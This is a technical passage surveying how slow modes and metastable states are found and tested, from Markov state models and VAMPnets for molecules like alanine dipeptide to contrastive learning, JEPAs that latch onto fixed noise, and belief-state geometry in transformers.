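Alanine dipeptide, a molecule of 22 atoms, is the usual test case. Its slow motions are almost entirely rotations about two bonds in its backbone, described by the angles φ and ψ. Chemists can therefore plot its metastable sets in two dimensions and check an algorithm's results against them. In *VAMPnets for deep learning of molecular kinetics*, Mardt, Pasquali and colleagues (2017) analysed a 250-nanosecond simulation with a snapshot every picosecond (a thousandth of a nanosecond) and found six metastable sets.

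The slowest process, with a relaxation time of more than a nanosecond, is a switch between negative and positive φ. The next is a switch between two ranges of ψ while φ is negative, and the third is a similar switch while φ is positive. With only two sets, the boundary separated negative from positive φ. A third set split the negative side by ψ, so the sets form a hierarchy. With eight sets, the method began to divide regions that the molecule only passes through, so the extra sets no longer all corresponded to stable states.

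### Testing the relaxation times

For an exactly Markovian process, the relaxation time −τ/ln|λ(τ)| is the same at every lag τ. If the small states leave out information that affects later transitions, the calculated relaxation time usually rises with the lag, as it did for the corridor's left and right halves. Modellers plot the relaxation time against the lag and use a lag at which the curve has levelled off. For alanine dipeptide, the two slowest relaxation times level off at a lag of about 50 picoseconds.

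A level curve is good evidence but not proof. *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling* (2017) explains that the eigenvectors must also stay the same as the lag changes. The Chapman–Kolmogorov test checks this by comparing the transition matrix for a short lag τ, raised to the nth power, with the matrix estimated directly from the data at a lag of nτ. For a Markov process the two agree, apart from sampling error.

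A model of the 100-cell corridor with two states, "left half" and "right half", fails the test when estimated at a lag of one step. It predicts that after 1,000 steps the fly is equally likely to be in either half, but the fly is in its original half 82% of the time. *Nonlinear Discovery of Slow Molecular Modes using State-Free Reversible VAMPnets* (2019) reports a model of alanine dipeptide that passed a variant of the test. The model, built at a lag of 20 picoseconds, correctly predicted the relaxation times that separate models gave at lags of 10, 40 and 100 picoseconds.

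Both tests check whether a model is self-consistent, and a model can pass them while missing the slowest process. For example, suppose an observer can tell left halves from right halves but can't tell the fly's two rooms apart. The relaxation time in the observer's model is the same at every lag, and the model passes the Chapman–Kolmogorov test perfectly. Yet it omits the fly's movement between rooms, which is about 700 times slower.

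### Scores on held-out data

Modellers also need a way to compare different coordinates and clusterings. The variational approach to conformational dynamics (VAC) scores them using the bound that Klus and colleagues proved for reversible processes. The score is the sum of the autocorrelations of m uncorrelated functions, and a higher score means a better approximation to the slow modes, even if the true eigenvalues are unknown. Prediction error is a poor guide because a constant function is perfectly predictable.

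The variational approach for Markov processes (VAMP) extends this to irreversible processes by using singular values. Its most common version, VAMP-2, is

R₂ = ‖C₀₀^(−1/2) C₀₁ C₁₁^(−1/2)‖²,

where C₀₀ and C₁₁ are the covariance matrices of the functions at the start and end of the lag, C₀₁ is the covariance between the two times, and the double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squares of all the entries. The outer factors whiten the functions, as in slow feature analysis. The score is then the sum of the squared correlations of the best-matched pairs. In the fly's house at a lag of one step, "which room" adds 0.998 to the score and "which half of room A" adds 0.25.

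As with slow feature analysis, a flexible model can score too well by fitting noise, so modellers compute the score on held-out data. Mardt and colleagues held out a random tenth of the snapshot pairs, so most held-out pairs had close neighbours in the training set, only a picosecond away. Holding out a separate simulation would be a harder test.

Their error bars have a similar limitation. They come from 100 training runs on different random splits of one simulation, so they show how much the result depends on the training and the split, but not how much a second simulation might differ from the first.

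### Neural networks that find slow modes

A poor choice at any step of the recipe can spoil the result. Mardt and colleagues replaced the whole sequence with a neural network, the VAMPnet. Two identical copies of the network each receive one of two snapshots taken one lag apart. Each copy outputs soft memberships that add up to 1, and training adjusts the network to maximise the VAMP-2 score.

For alanine dipeptide, the network received the positions of the ten non-hydrogen atoms but not the angles φ and ψ. When the researchers forced the information through a layer of two units, the activations of those units had correlations of 0.95 and 0.92 with the two angles. Training the network to find persistent features therefore led it to variables that people already used. But even at the best lags, under 40% of training runs found all three slow processes, mainly because the third occurs so rarely.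 The published relaxation times leave out the failed runs.

A harder test used a 1.11-millisecond simulation of NTL9, a small protein. The input was 666 measures of how close pairs of its amino acids were. With two outputs, the network separated folded from unfolded states. With five, it divided the folded state into a stable form and a looser one, and the unfolded state into a mostly shapeless form, a partly folded one and a misfolded one. Its relaxation times were about the same as those of a conventional model with 40 states. An earlier Markov state model, cited in *GraphVAMPNet, using graph neural networks and variational approach to markov processes* (2022), estimated the folding time at 18 microseconds.

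The review *Machine learning for molecular simulation* (2019) predicted that such networks would eventually dominate the field. Seven years later, Vincent Voelz writes in the roundtable that TICA remains popular, partly because people can see which coordinates its slow modes depend on.

VAMPnets can also do badly. Jones-McCormick (2026), in *Detecting Metastable Basins in High Dimensions via Marginal Trajectory Distribution Discrimination*, compared several methods on artificial systems with known metastable sets, first in two or three dimensions and then with random noise dimensions added to bring the total to 100. The table gives average scores over ten repetitions, where 1 is a perfect match with the true sets and 0 is no better than chance.

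| System | Dimensions | VAMPnet | Markov state model | Jones-McCormick's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rings | 2 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Two rings | 100 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian clusters | 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian clusters | 100 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Helix | 3 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Helix | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The comparison puts VAMPnets at a disadvantage because they learn from moves between sets, which the systems rarely or never made. Jones-McCormick's method starts many simulations from each of two states and trains a classifier to tell, from a later snapshot, which state a simulation started in. If the classifier can't do much better than guessing, the two states belong to the same set. This is close to Wentworth's idea that a good variable lets an observer tell two starting points apart later. The method requires a simulator that can start from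 any chosen state.

On the same simulations of alanine dipeptide, the method drew a clean boundary between two sets when it used only φ and ψ, but found too many sets when it used all 66 atomic coordinates. Jones-McCormick suggests that some of the other coordinates had not yet mixed. The number of sets depended on what the observer measured.

### Three kinds of misleading result

Poor coordinates make processes look faster than they are. *Effective Dynamics and Transition Pathways from Koopman-Inspired Neural Learning of Collective Variables* (Sikorski, Donati and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for reversible processes. If we keep only some coordinates and average the dynamics over the rest, each eigenvalue of the reduced process is no larger than the corresponding eigenvalue of the full process, with both sets sorted from largest to smallest. A slow mode keeps its exact eigenvalue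 if it depends only on the coordinates that remain. The paper's method, ISOKANN, therefore trains a network to find soft memberships that contain the slow modes.

Rare events cause the opposite error. Voelz often analyses data from Folding@home, a project that runs huge numbers of short simulations on volunteers' computers. If many simulations start from a folded protein and one happens to unfold, TICA and VAMP tend to return the difference between that simulation and the rest as an important slow mode.

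Estimated relaxation times can be badly wrong when they rest on a single event. Suppose there are 100 simulations of 1,000 snapshots each, and in one of them the protein unfolds halfway through and stays unfolded. A two-state model that counts transitions as they happened gives a relaxation time of about 99,400 snapshots. If the modeller also averages the data with its time reversal, to make the model reversible, the time falls to about 1,000. One event leaves the rate of unfolding uncertain by a factor of about 200, yet either figure would rank this mode above a genuine process that has a relaxation time of 500 snapshots and happens hundreds of times.

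Michael O'Connor and Xuhui Huang write in the roundtable that the slowest motion of a protein is sometimes a local rearrangement unrelated to what the protein does, so they also look for groups of coordinates that change together. Gerhard Stock used this approach on T4 lysozyme, an enzyme with a "mouth" that opens and closes. Of about 400 contacts between parts of the molecule, roughly 90% were uncorrelated with the others. One group of about 30 contacts described the mouth's opening and closing.

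If 30 contacts all reflect a variable, one could estimate it from any sizeable subset of them, so the variable is also close to redundant in the sense used for natural latents. Chemists adopted this test for practical reasons, but it suggests that slowness is a better criterion when combined with redundancy.

Edina Rosta and Ahmed Fadhluddin compared speeding up a system's slowest mode with speeding up one specific transition. For a model landscape with nine wells, they calculated which added forces, within a fixed limit, would best accelerate each. The forces chosen for the slowest mode made overall relaxation 1,308 times faster but slowed the transition between two chosen wells to 0.76 times its original speed. Forces chosen for that transition made it 947 times faster. The slowest mode was thus a poor guide to one specific transition, although it was the right guide to how long the whole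 system takes to stop depending on its starting point.

### Disagreements after two decades

Zuckerman and colleagues offer no consensus on how to build these models. One dispute is whether to impose reversibility. A molecule at equilibrium obeys it, but simulations start from chosen structures and are usually too short to reach equilibrium. Giuseppe Giangreco and Amedeo Caflisch argue that imposing reversibility on such data usually creates false shortcuts and makes the molecule's motion seem too fast, as in the single-unfolding example. They prefer to discard the poorly sampled regions first.

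Researchers also disagree about how to handle memory, meaning a summary's dependence on its past. They usually lengthen the lag until that dependence fades, but for some proteins the lag reaches about 100 nanoseconds, which is long enough to skip over the events that explain a transition. O'Connor and Huang expect future models to include memory explicitly.

Daniel Zuckerman would give up the Markov assumption. His approach adds a second transition matrix, built from simulations that restart in state A whenever they reach state B. With enough data, the average time from A to B is correct for any lag and any clustering. However, the researcher has to choose A and B before starting, which requires knowing which states matter.

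The contributors also disagree about what the final product should be. Gregory Bowman uses models with thousands or tens of thousands of small states to predict experiments, because instruments respond to details of a protein's shape that may not correlate with its metastable sets. He uses coarser models mainly for interpretation. Christof Schütte regards the large matrix as a step towards finding a few variables whose dynamics reproduce the slow behaviour of the whole system. Schütte's aim is closer to the search for abstractions, but Bowman's practice suggests that a summary that predicts slow changes well may not predict a particular measurement well.

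### Timescales from a learned linear model

Another kind of network, the Koopman autoencoder, encodes the state as a list of numbers, moves that list forward in time by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, and decodes the result. Researchers can calculate relaxation times from the matrix's eigenvalues. In *Learning Metastable Dynamics*, Majumdar, Salamati and colleagues (2026) ask when these times are correct. They study the average path of a random process. If the network reproduces that path perfectly, it takes the same time as the real system to get from one region to another.

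With an imperfect network, only half of this result holds. Suppose the network's prediction is always within ε of the truth. When the prediction enters the target region, the real system must be within ε of that region, but it may have got there earlier. The network's time is therefore an upper limit on the time the real system takes to come within ε of the target. A short time in the network rules out a long one in the system, but a long time in the network proves little. Majumdar and colleagues instead interpret the inequality as showing that long times in the network imply long times in the system.

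Majumdar and colleagues experimented on simulated computer servers instead of molecules. When a server is slow, users resend their requests, which can keep it overloaded long after the original cause has gone. As expected, the network's largest eigenvalue rose towards 1 as requests arrived faster. It was 0.9973 for runs of 10,000 time steps and 0.9947 for runs of 1,000. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the second value is still close to 1. But if the sampling interval was the same, the relaxation time fell from about 370 steps to 188. Small differences between eigenvalues near 1 correspond to large differences in relaxation time, so it is better to report the times.

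### What no algorithm can learn from data

More data doesn't always solve these problems. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) study whether an algorithm can learn the transfer operator's spectrum, which includes its eigenvalues, from examples of states and their successors in systems without randomness.

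For some broad classes of system, no algorithm converges to the correct spectrum for every system in the class as its data, model size or running time grows. An algorithm that makes random choices can't guarantee success with a probability above 50% either. One such class is the continuous, reversible, area-preserving motions of a disc.

The slides *What can we learn about a dynamical system from data?* (Colbrook, 2025) outline the proof. If each step rotates the whole disc by half a turn, every point returns after two steps, and the spectrum contains only 1 and −1. If the angle instead varies with distance from the centre, the spectrum is an entire circle of complex numbers, which includes i, the square root of −1.

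Suppose that an algorithm always converges. When run on the second kind of system, it must output a value near i after a finite amount of data. An adversary can then construct a system that matches all the data so far but is the half-turn with its points relabelled, so i isn't in its spectrum. The adversary repeats this construction in one new ring of the disc after another. On the resulting system, the algorithm outputs a value near i infinitely often, although the spectrum contains only 1 and −1.

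An algorithm that converges and gives error bounds exists if the system preserves volume, as frictionless motion does, and the researcher also knows a limit on how far apart two nearby states can land after one step. If one of these conditions is missing, the algorithm has to take two limits one after the other, for example letting the amount of data go to infinity before enlarging the family of functions. If both are missing, it needs three. A process with a finite list of states, like the fly's house, is easy by comparison. The theorem concerns the worst case in a class, so it doesn't mean that any particular molecule is hard.

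Even with both conditions, no single-limit algorithm can decide whether a system has any eigenvalue other than 1. Such an algorithm can find approximate eigenfunctions, which may be enough for grading abstractions. If one step takes a function φ to λφ with an error of at most ε, the error after n steps is at most nε. A mode with ε = 0.001 therefore has an error of at most 0.1 after 100 steps, whether or not an exact eigenfunction exists.

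Colbrook and colleagues applied these error bounds to monthly satellite maps of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. Extended dynamic mode decomposition, the standard method, produced many eigenvalues that were artefacts of its limited family of functions. Only 17 had small errors. They corresponded to the average ice cover, the yearly cycle and a slow decline concentrated in the Barents and Kara Seas. The decline had a decay time of 233 months, and the record is only a little more than twice that long. Forecasts that used the error bounds to remove unreliable modes beat a leading deep learning model at lead times beyond one month.

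The error bounds must be applied carefully when a process is random. In the fly's house, "which room" is an exact eigenfunction, but the root-mean-square difference between its value and 0.999 times its previous value is 0.045, because the fly occasionally changes rooms. Separating this randomness from a real error would require averaging over many continuations from the same state.

### From molecules to activations

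Researchers can apply several of these checks to a neural network with few changes. They need only recordings of its activations to plot relaxation times against the lag and compute VAMP scores on held-out data. For a language model, they should hold out whole documents, since neighbouring words share a topic. They should also count how often a supposed slow feature changes. If each document has only one topic, the recordings contain no changes of topic, and the measured relaxation time depends on the documents' length.

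The Chapman–Kolmogorov test is harder to interpret for most language models because they are transformers, which process each new word using stored activations from earlier words. The activations at one layer for the latest word are therefore not a complete state, and two texts that match there can continue differently. A failed test would show that the recording leaves out something relevant, but the slow feature could still be real. In a recurrent network that generates its own input, the full internal state and latest output do determine the probabilities of everything that follows.

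One remedy is to treat the activations for several successive words as a single state. Another is to use a hidden Markov model, which treats the observations as noisy signs of an unseen Markov process. *Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* (2013) proposes a test for such models that could also be used here. The test is to fit the model at a single lag, use it to predict the relaxation times that a direct analysis would give at longer lags, and compare the predictions with the results of that analysis.

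VAMP still applies to text, but guarantees that depend on reversibility don't. We also can't assume a steady state. A network that tracks its position in a document contains a quantity that rises steadily throughout, and a search for slow modes may rank that quantity first. Subtracting the average activation at each position removes much of this effect. Colbrook and colleagues' guarantees assume that we observe the full state, so they don't apply when we observe only one layer.

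Results on alanine dipeptide can also be checked against known answers, because chemists knew about φ and ψ before anyone trained a network to find them. No such answers are known for ordinary text, so the nearest equivalent is a network trained on artificial data whose hidden states and transition rules the researcher wrote.

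## Experiments on networks trained on data with known structure

With artificial data, researchers can calculate the slow modes in advance, train a network on an ordinary objective and check whether its representation contains those modes. VAMPnets can't show whether networks learn slow modes from ordinary objectives, because VAMPnets are trained on a score for slow modes. The objectives below come from mainstream machine learning, and none is defined in terms of eigenvalues.

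### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network on pairs of views of the same example, such as two crops of one photograph. The network has to score matching pairs as similar and views of different examples as dissimilar. *Contrastive Learning Can Find an Optimal Basis for Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison, 2022) showed that such pairs define a Markov chain. Each step starts from one view, picks an example that could have produced it, and then picks a new view of that example. A step need not correspond to the passage of time. An eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ has a mean squared difference of 2 − 2λ between paired views, as in slow feature analysis, so eigenfunctions with eigenvalues close to 1 nearly agree across views.

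For several popular contrastive losses, the best possible similarity score is the ratio of how often two views occur as a pair to how often they would by chance, although one of the losses fixes this ratio only up to a constant factor. If we treat successive positions of the fly in the two-room house as pairs of views, the ratio is 2.999 for A1 with itself, 0.999 for A1 with A2, and 0.001 for A1 with either half of room B. Every eigenfunction contributes to these ratios. For example, 2.999 is the sum of 1 from the constant function, 0.999 from "which room" and 1 from "which half of room A". Kernel principal component analysis, which splits a table of similarities into components in order of size, therefore recovers the eigenfunctions, slowest first.

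Johnson and colleagues also prove that the slowest eigenfunctions are the best ones to keep if all we know about a future target is that it nearly agrees across views. Suppose the target's mean squared difference between paired views is at most ε, and we predict it with a weighted sum of d functions. The d slowest eigenfunctions then give the smallest possible worst-case error. If we keep the constant function and "which room" for the fly, the mean squared error is at most ε. If we keep the constant function and "which half of room A" instead, the error can reach 500ε, because the target might depend on the room. The guarantee is of little use if the target is "which half of room A", since that often differs between paired views.

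The experiments tested the theory on two tasks whose exact eigenfunctions could be calculated. In the first, each example was a rectangular region of a grid, and a view was a random point inside it. In the second, each example was a handwritten digit, and a view was a sample of pixels from a rotated and shifted copy. With enough tuning, networks with quite different output layers recovered good approximations of the same eigenfunctions, and more than one loss worked. The predicted relation between eigenvalues and mean squared differences didn't hold in untrained networks but emerged during training.

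Recovery got worse when Johnson and colleagues restricted the output layer, for example by reducing the number of outputs or fixing the length of the output vector. SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, implicitly imposes such a restriction. Recovery also got worse when each view kept more of the digit's pixels. Views of different digits were then easier to tell apart, so more eigenvalues crowded towards 1 and the gaps between them shrank. They cite an argument that standard image augmentations cause the same crowding. The evidence is therefore weakest under the conditions in which people normally use these methods.

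### One target for many training methods

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextures*, extend the result to any method that learns from the association between an input and a second variable, which they call the context. The table gives some examples from Zhai's doctoral thesis (2025), also called *Contextures*.

| Training method | Input | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised image classification | Image | Label of the object |
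| Image–caption matching | Image | Caption |
| Masked-word prediction | Text | The same text with words masked |
| Next-token prediction | Text | The first part of the text |
| Nearest neighbours | Data point | One of its neighbours |

Zhai and colleagues analyze the expectation operator, which maps any function of the context to its expected value given the input. If the input is the present state of a process and the context is its state one lag later, this is the transfer operator. They prove that several training objectives reach their minimum exactly when the network's d outputs span the same space as the operator's d leading singular functions. In the time-lagged case, these are the functions that VAMPnets are trained to find.

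In ordinary classification, the loss gives extra weight to large classes, which changes the leading functions unless one corrects for class size. In regression and denoising autoencoders, the leading functions also depend on the units and scale of the network's target. The paper's theorems cover squared-error and spectral losses, so they don't automatically apply to language models, which train on cross-entropy. The theorems also assume that the network can represent any function and is trained perfectly.

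Zhai and colleagues tested how closely a real network approaches this ideal, using a table of abalone measurements. The context for each animal was one of its 30 nearest neighbours. They calculated the 128 leading eigenfunctions exactly and trained networks of various sizes with VICReg, a method that gives paired inputs similar outputs while keeping the outputs varied and uncorrelated. They repeated each configuration with 15 random initialisations. The best sizes scored about 0.9 on canonical correlation analysis, where 1 means that the learned functions and the exact eigenfunctions span the same space.

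Larger networks came closer to the exact eigenfunctions only up to a point. With three hidden layers, the match was best at a width of 512 units and declined at greater widths. A wider network can represent everything a narrower one can, so Zhai and colleagues suspect that the larger networks were harder to train in the same number of passes through the data. They conclude that once a network is close to the leading functions, making it larger helps little, and that better contexts would help more.

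A good context is moderately associated with the input. If the two are identical or independent, the network learns nothing useful. Prediction error on two other datasets, about credit approvals and breast cancer, was highest when the association was very strong or very weak. For a process in time, the lag determines how strong the association is. Similarly, "which room" was a good natural latent only at moderate lags.

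### Agreement between separately trained networks

These results suggest why different learners might converge. If two networks both span the leading functions of the same context, their representations are linear transformations of each other. The abalone experiment compared networks only with the exact eigenfunctions, but because the score is an average of squared correlations, a geometric argument shows that two networks that each score 0.9 against the same functions must score at least 0.6 against each other.

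Zhai and colleagues relate this to the "platonic representation hypothesis" that large networks are converging on a shared model of reality. They note that people design the contexts, so a network's leading functions are more subjective than the word "reality" suggests. This makes precise the criticism that networks may share concepts because they share data. Two networks trained with the same context should learn similar leading functions even if the context is arbitrary, while networks trained with different contexts may not.

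Comparing individual neurons would often miss such agreement. *Social-JEPA* (2026) explains why for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict representations instead of raw data. If such a network predicts perfectly, we can multiply its representation by any invertible matrix, adjust the predictor to match, and still have zero error. So two training runs can learn the same space in different coordinates, which is a reason to fit a linear map between their representations before comparing them.

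Real learners see slightly different data, so agreement between them also has to hold when their behaviour differs slightly. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies this for transducers, which are systems with hidden states that receive actions and produce outputs. With ordinary states and probabilities, some behaviours have several implementations with no approximate common structure. The paper's positive result is for linear transducers, whose states are vectors and whose "probabilities" may be negative. If a reference system needs only finitely many dimensions, the smallest linear model of any system that behaves within a small distance ε of it maps onto the reference system's smallest model with an error proportional to ε.

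If two linear models have exactly the same behaviour and are both as small as possible, they differ only by a change of coordinates, so they have the same eigenvalues and therefore the same relaxation times. This is perhaps the clearest theoretical link between decay rates and convergence, but trained networks are rarely the smallest models of their behaviour, and Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found a linear transducer inside one.

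### Regimes that never change

A JEPA has an encoder, which turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor, which uses that list to forecast the list for a later observation. Since the network produces its own targets, it could reach zero error by giving every observation the same list. Designers guard against this collapse, for example, by penalising outputs that don't vary or by taking the targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

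*Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues, 2025) considers recordings from several dynamical regimes, such as sine waves and random processes. Each recording stays in one regime, so a regime's indicator, which is 1 inside the regime and 0 elsewhere, never changes along a recording and has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The paper proves that an idealised JEPA with a linear predictor reaches its minimum loss of zero when the encoder outputs these indicators and the predictor leaves them unchanged.

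A constant output also reaches zero, as does the phase of a noiseless sine wave if the predictor can rotate it forward. The theorem shows that the regimes are among the best solutions, but not that training will find them.

The researchers generated 10,000 sequences from each of 18 regimes and trained a JEPA to predict the representation of a later stretch of a sequence from an earlier one. They then sorted the representations into 18 clusters and measured purity, the share of sequences that belong to the most common regime in their cluster. Purity was 65% for the JEPA and 39% for an autoencoder, which used an identical encoder but was trained to reconstruct its input. The difference therefore comes from the training objective. The JEPA's two stretches overlapped by two-thirds, which could make the task easier, but the researchers report satisfactory results without any overlap.

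When the researchers initialised the predictor as the identity matrix, it stayed within 2.3% of the identity and moved the cluster centres by less than 1% on average. They interpret its eigenvalues as evidence that it had learned to preserve 18 dimensions, one for each regime. But the representation had 32 dimensions, and a matrix this close to the identity must have all its eigenvalues within about 0.14 of 1, so they can drop only slightly after the eighteenth. When the researchers initialised the predictor at random, it reached the same low loss with a matrix far from the identity, and the clusters were still visible. So the objective determines a space of functions, and the initialisation influences which coordinates the network uses for it.

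Because the regimes never switch, this experiment tests whether a network finds conserved quantities, not whether it ranks quantities that decay at different rates. The loss also doesn't distinguish a regime from anything else that stays constant within a recording and differs between recordings, such as dirt on a camera lens.

### When the slowest feature is noise

Sobal and colleagues (2022) had already shown in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* that this can go badly wrong. They trained a network on a million 17-frame videos of a dot moving around a square, giving it the dot's displacement at each step as an action. Background noise in the videos either changed at every frame or stayed fixed throughout a video. They then tested whether a linear readout could recover the dot's position.

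The JEPAs did well when the noise changed at every frame, because unpredictable noise can't help with prediction. When the noise was fixed, they failed to track the moving dot, even after the researchers tuned the settings separately for each noise level. A single extra stationary dot caused a similar drop. Networks that had to reconstruct the image kept track of the moving dot even when the noise was 1.5 times as bright.

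An encoder that copies the background noise and ignores everything else achieves the lowest possible loss. The noise is the same in the next frame, so the prediction error is zero. It varies from video to video, so the penalty for constant outputs is zero. It is also independent across pixels, so the penalty for redundant outputs is zero.

A search for slow modes should also return this noise, just as slow feature analysis would rank a slowly dimming lamp first. The natural latent conditions do a little better. If the two parts are successive frames, the noise can be inferred from either one, so it is redundant. But the frames also share information about the dot, so the noise alone has a mediation error. A summary that explains everything the frames share would have to include both the noise and the information about the dot.

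Sobal and colleagues showed that copying the noise is an optimal solution, but not that training prefers it. An appendix to *H-JEPA* (2026) tries to close this gap with an argument that doesn't assume a particular predictor or Gaussian noise. The appendix acknowledges that the argument can't separate the background from a distractor that moves predictably, such as a clock or a fan. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) adds that most patches of a typical video frame barely change. A network can therefore predict the average patch well without learning much about motion.

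### Attempts to keep the fast features

One remedy is to change what the network compares. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, reproduced the failure with a contrastive JEPA on the moving dot and with a different kind of network on videos of a real pendulum. Both networks had to distinguish the correct future frame from frames of other videos. The fixed noise identifies the video, so a network could pass this test using the noise alone. The pendulum network, which had only two output numbers, normally arranged its outputs in a ring that followed the pendulum's angle, but fixed noise broke the ring into separate clusters for different videos.

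Gulati and Nemenman then took the wrong answers from other moments of the same video. The noise is the same in all of these frames, so it no longer helps the network pick the right answer, and the network has to represent something that changes. The ring reappeared, and the errors for both systems fell to about the level of a network trained directly on the correct positions or angles. In the dot experiment, the remaining errors were largest when the noise persisted for about as long as the video, and longer videos reduced them.

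This remedy discards whatever is constant in a video, including things one might want to keep. If the pendulums had different lengths, training would not reward the network for representing the length. Similarly, when each document has only one topic, the topic is constant throughout the document, like the fixed noise in a video. A rule that removes nuisances because they change slowly will also remove slow abstractions.

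Another remedy is inverse dynamics, which trains the network to infer the agent's action from two successive representations. Sobal and colleagues found that this kept the dot in every noise condition but failed to capture other dots the agent didn't control. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limitation in a simple version of Pong in which the agent controls both bats. The table gives the error of a flexible readout for each part of the game, where 0 is perfect and 1 is about as bad as always guessing the average.

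| Network | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

LeWorldModel is a recent JEPA that prevents collapse by pushing its representations towards a Gaussian distribution. Trained on Pong with default settings, it kept the slowly changing score and lost everything that moved quickly, including information about the ball that an untrained network still had. The representation had 192 dimensions for a game with six state variables, not counting velocities, so lack of space wasn't the cause. Karmann and colleagues describe the problem as a fundamental limitation of how these networks prevent collapse, but their results are more mixed. Tuning recovered most of the information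 in Pong but almost none of what was missing in a golf game with moving obstacles.

MotionJEPA adds a second encoder for the difference between successive frames and trains the main representation to predict that encoder's output. Anything that moves appears in the difference image, whether or not the agent controls it. The method kept all the features in Pong and nearly all the information in the golf game, using the same settings for both games.

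Researchers have not settled on a general solution, and in November 2026 *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* still described the flaw as unsolved. In a robot manipulation task, a linear readout could find the positions of the robot's gripper and a cube in LeWorldModel's representation, but fixed noise during training made both unreadable. A second model, Point-WM, lost accuracy, but both positions stayed readable if the readout used enough of the model's slow directions. According to the paper, such perfectly constant noise is unlikely in Point-WM's normal input.

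### Features that help predict each other

"JEPAs learn slow features" turns out to be an incomplete summary. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that a JEPA selects a whole set of features at once. Let Yₜ(S) be the values of the features in a set S at time t. Among the sets with the right amount of entropy for the representation, they prove that ideal training selects one that maximises

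I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S)),

the information that the set's present values provide about its own next values. This is close to the information bottleneck, with a fixed budget in place of a price for memory.

Slow features usually do well by this measure because their current values predict their later ones. Suppose there is space for only one bit about the fly. "Which room" gives 0.994 bits about its own value one step later, while "left or right half" gives 0.189. When features evolve independently, the best set can be found by ranking them individually. Otherwise, a feature can also be useful because it predicts another feature in the set.

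Levy and colleagues tested this with a collage of two images and a traffic light. At each step, one image stayed and a new one replaced the other. The light changed at random, so it had no persistence and its eigenvalue was zero. With probability q, its current colour determined which image would change next, and otherwise the choice was random. As q rose, a readout recovered the light's colour more accurately from the network's three-number representation, even though a ranking by persistence would have put the light last at every value of q.

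A network can also represent a persistent feature poorly when other features compete for space. In another experiment, two pairs of images competed, and the researchers made one pair better at predicting itself. The network then represented the other pair less well, although nothing about that pair had changed. When the researchers extended the competing set from two images to as many as 16, the representation of that set weakened because the whole set no longer fitted in the network. A feature's absence from a network is therefore weak evidence that the feature is a poor abstraction.

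A feature's usefulness for a task doesn't guarantee that a network will represent it either. Levy and colleagues cite an experiment by Ayan Pendharkar in which a visual cue determined which action would earn a reward. The cue changed independently at each step and the training objective didn't include the reward, so a readout could barely recover the cue.

The experiments on predictive closure used small artificial images and mostly three training runs per setting. They confirm the direction of these effects but don't measure their size in large networks.

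### Belief states in transformers

Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, rather than their own representations. Researchers have studied a small version of this task with hidden Markov models that emit one symbol at each step. Suppose we can't see the fly but hear a faint buzz that is an unreliable clue to its position. The best we can do is keep a probability for each of the four positions and update all four after each clue. This list of probabilities, called a belief state, contains everything from past observations that can help predict future ones.

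Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a transformer to predict the symbols of Mess3, a process with three hidden states. A belief state assigns a probability to each hidden state. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the belief states that can occur in Mess3 form a fractal there. A linear projection of the final activations in the residual stream, to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, closely reproduced this fractal, although the training data contained only the symbols. The match was better when the network's prediction loss was lower.

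This is good evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model with a simple readout, but it provides little evidence about slow modes in particular. A complete belief state includes both the fast and slow parts of the process. For the fly, it consists of three independent numbers, only one of which concerns the room. Mess3 also can't be used to test whether networks favor slower modes, because its three hidden states are interchangeable, which makes its two eigenvalues other than 1 equal. A better test would use a process with well-separated eigenvalues and a network too small to store the full belief state.

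Eigenvalues may play a more direct role in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from earlier symbols. An exact belief update processes the symbols in order, whereas an attention layer processes them in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) adapted the equations for optimal prediction to parallel processing. The modified equations predict in detail how much attention a trained transformer gives each earlier symbol and what information it passes on.

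A clue shifts our belief about the fly away from its long-run average. Without further clues, each step multiplies the part of the shift about the room by the eigenvalue 0.999, and the part about the half of the room by the eigenvalue 0.5. If an attention layer adds up the clues separately, a clue from t steps ago should have a weight proportional to 0.999ᵗ for the room and 0.5ᵗ for the half. In a process with a single relevant eigenvalue λ, attention should fall off as λᵗ. With two very different eigenvalues, the network would probably need separate attention heads, each of which computes one set of attention weights. A negative eigenvalue would also be a problem for a single head, because a clue's influence would change sign at every step, while attention weights are always positive.

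### A slow state in a model of the brain

On natural data, researchers usually can't calculate the slow modes, but they can remove a model's slow variables and measure how much worse it performs. In *State of Mind*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with a model that predicts brain scans of people watching films. Its state has a fast part, computed from the last 7.5 seconds of scans, and a slow part, which uses learned weights to combine fast states from the last three minutes.

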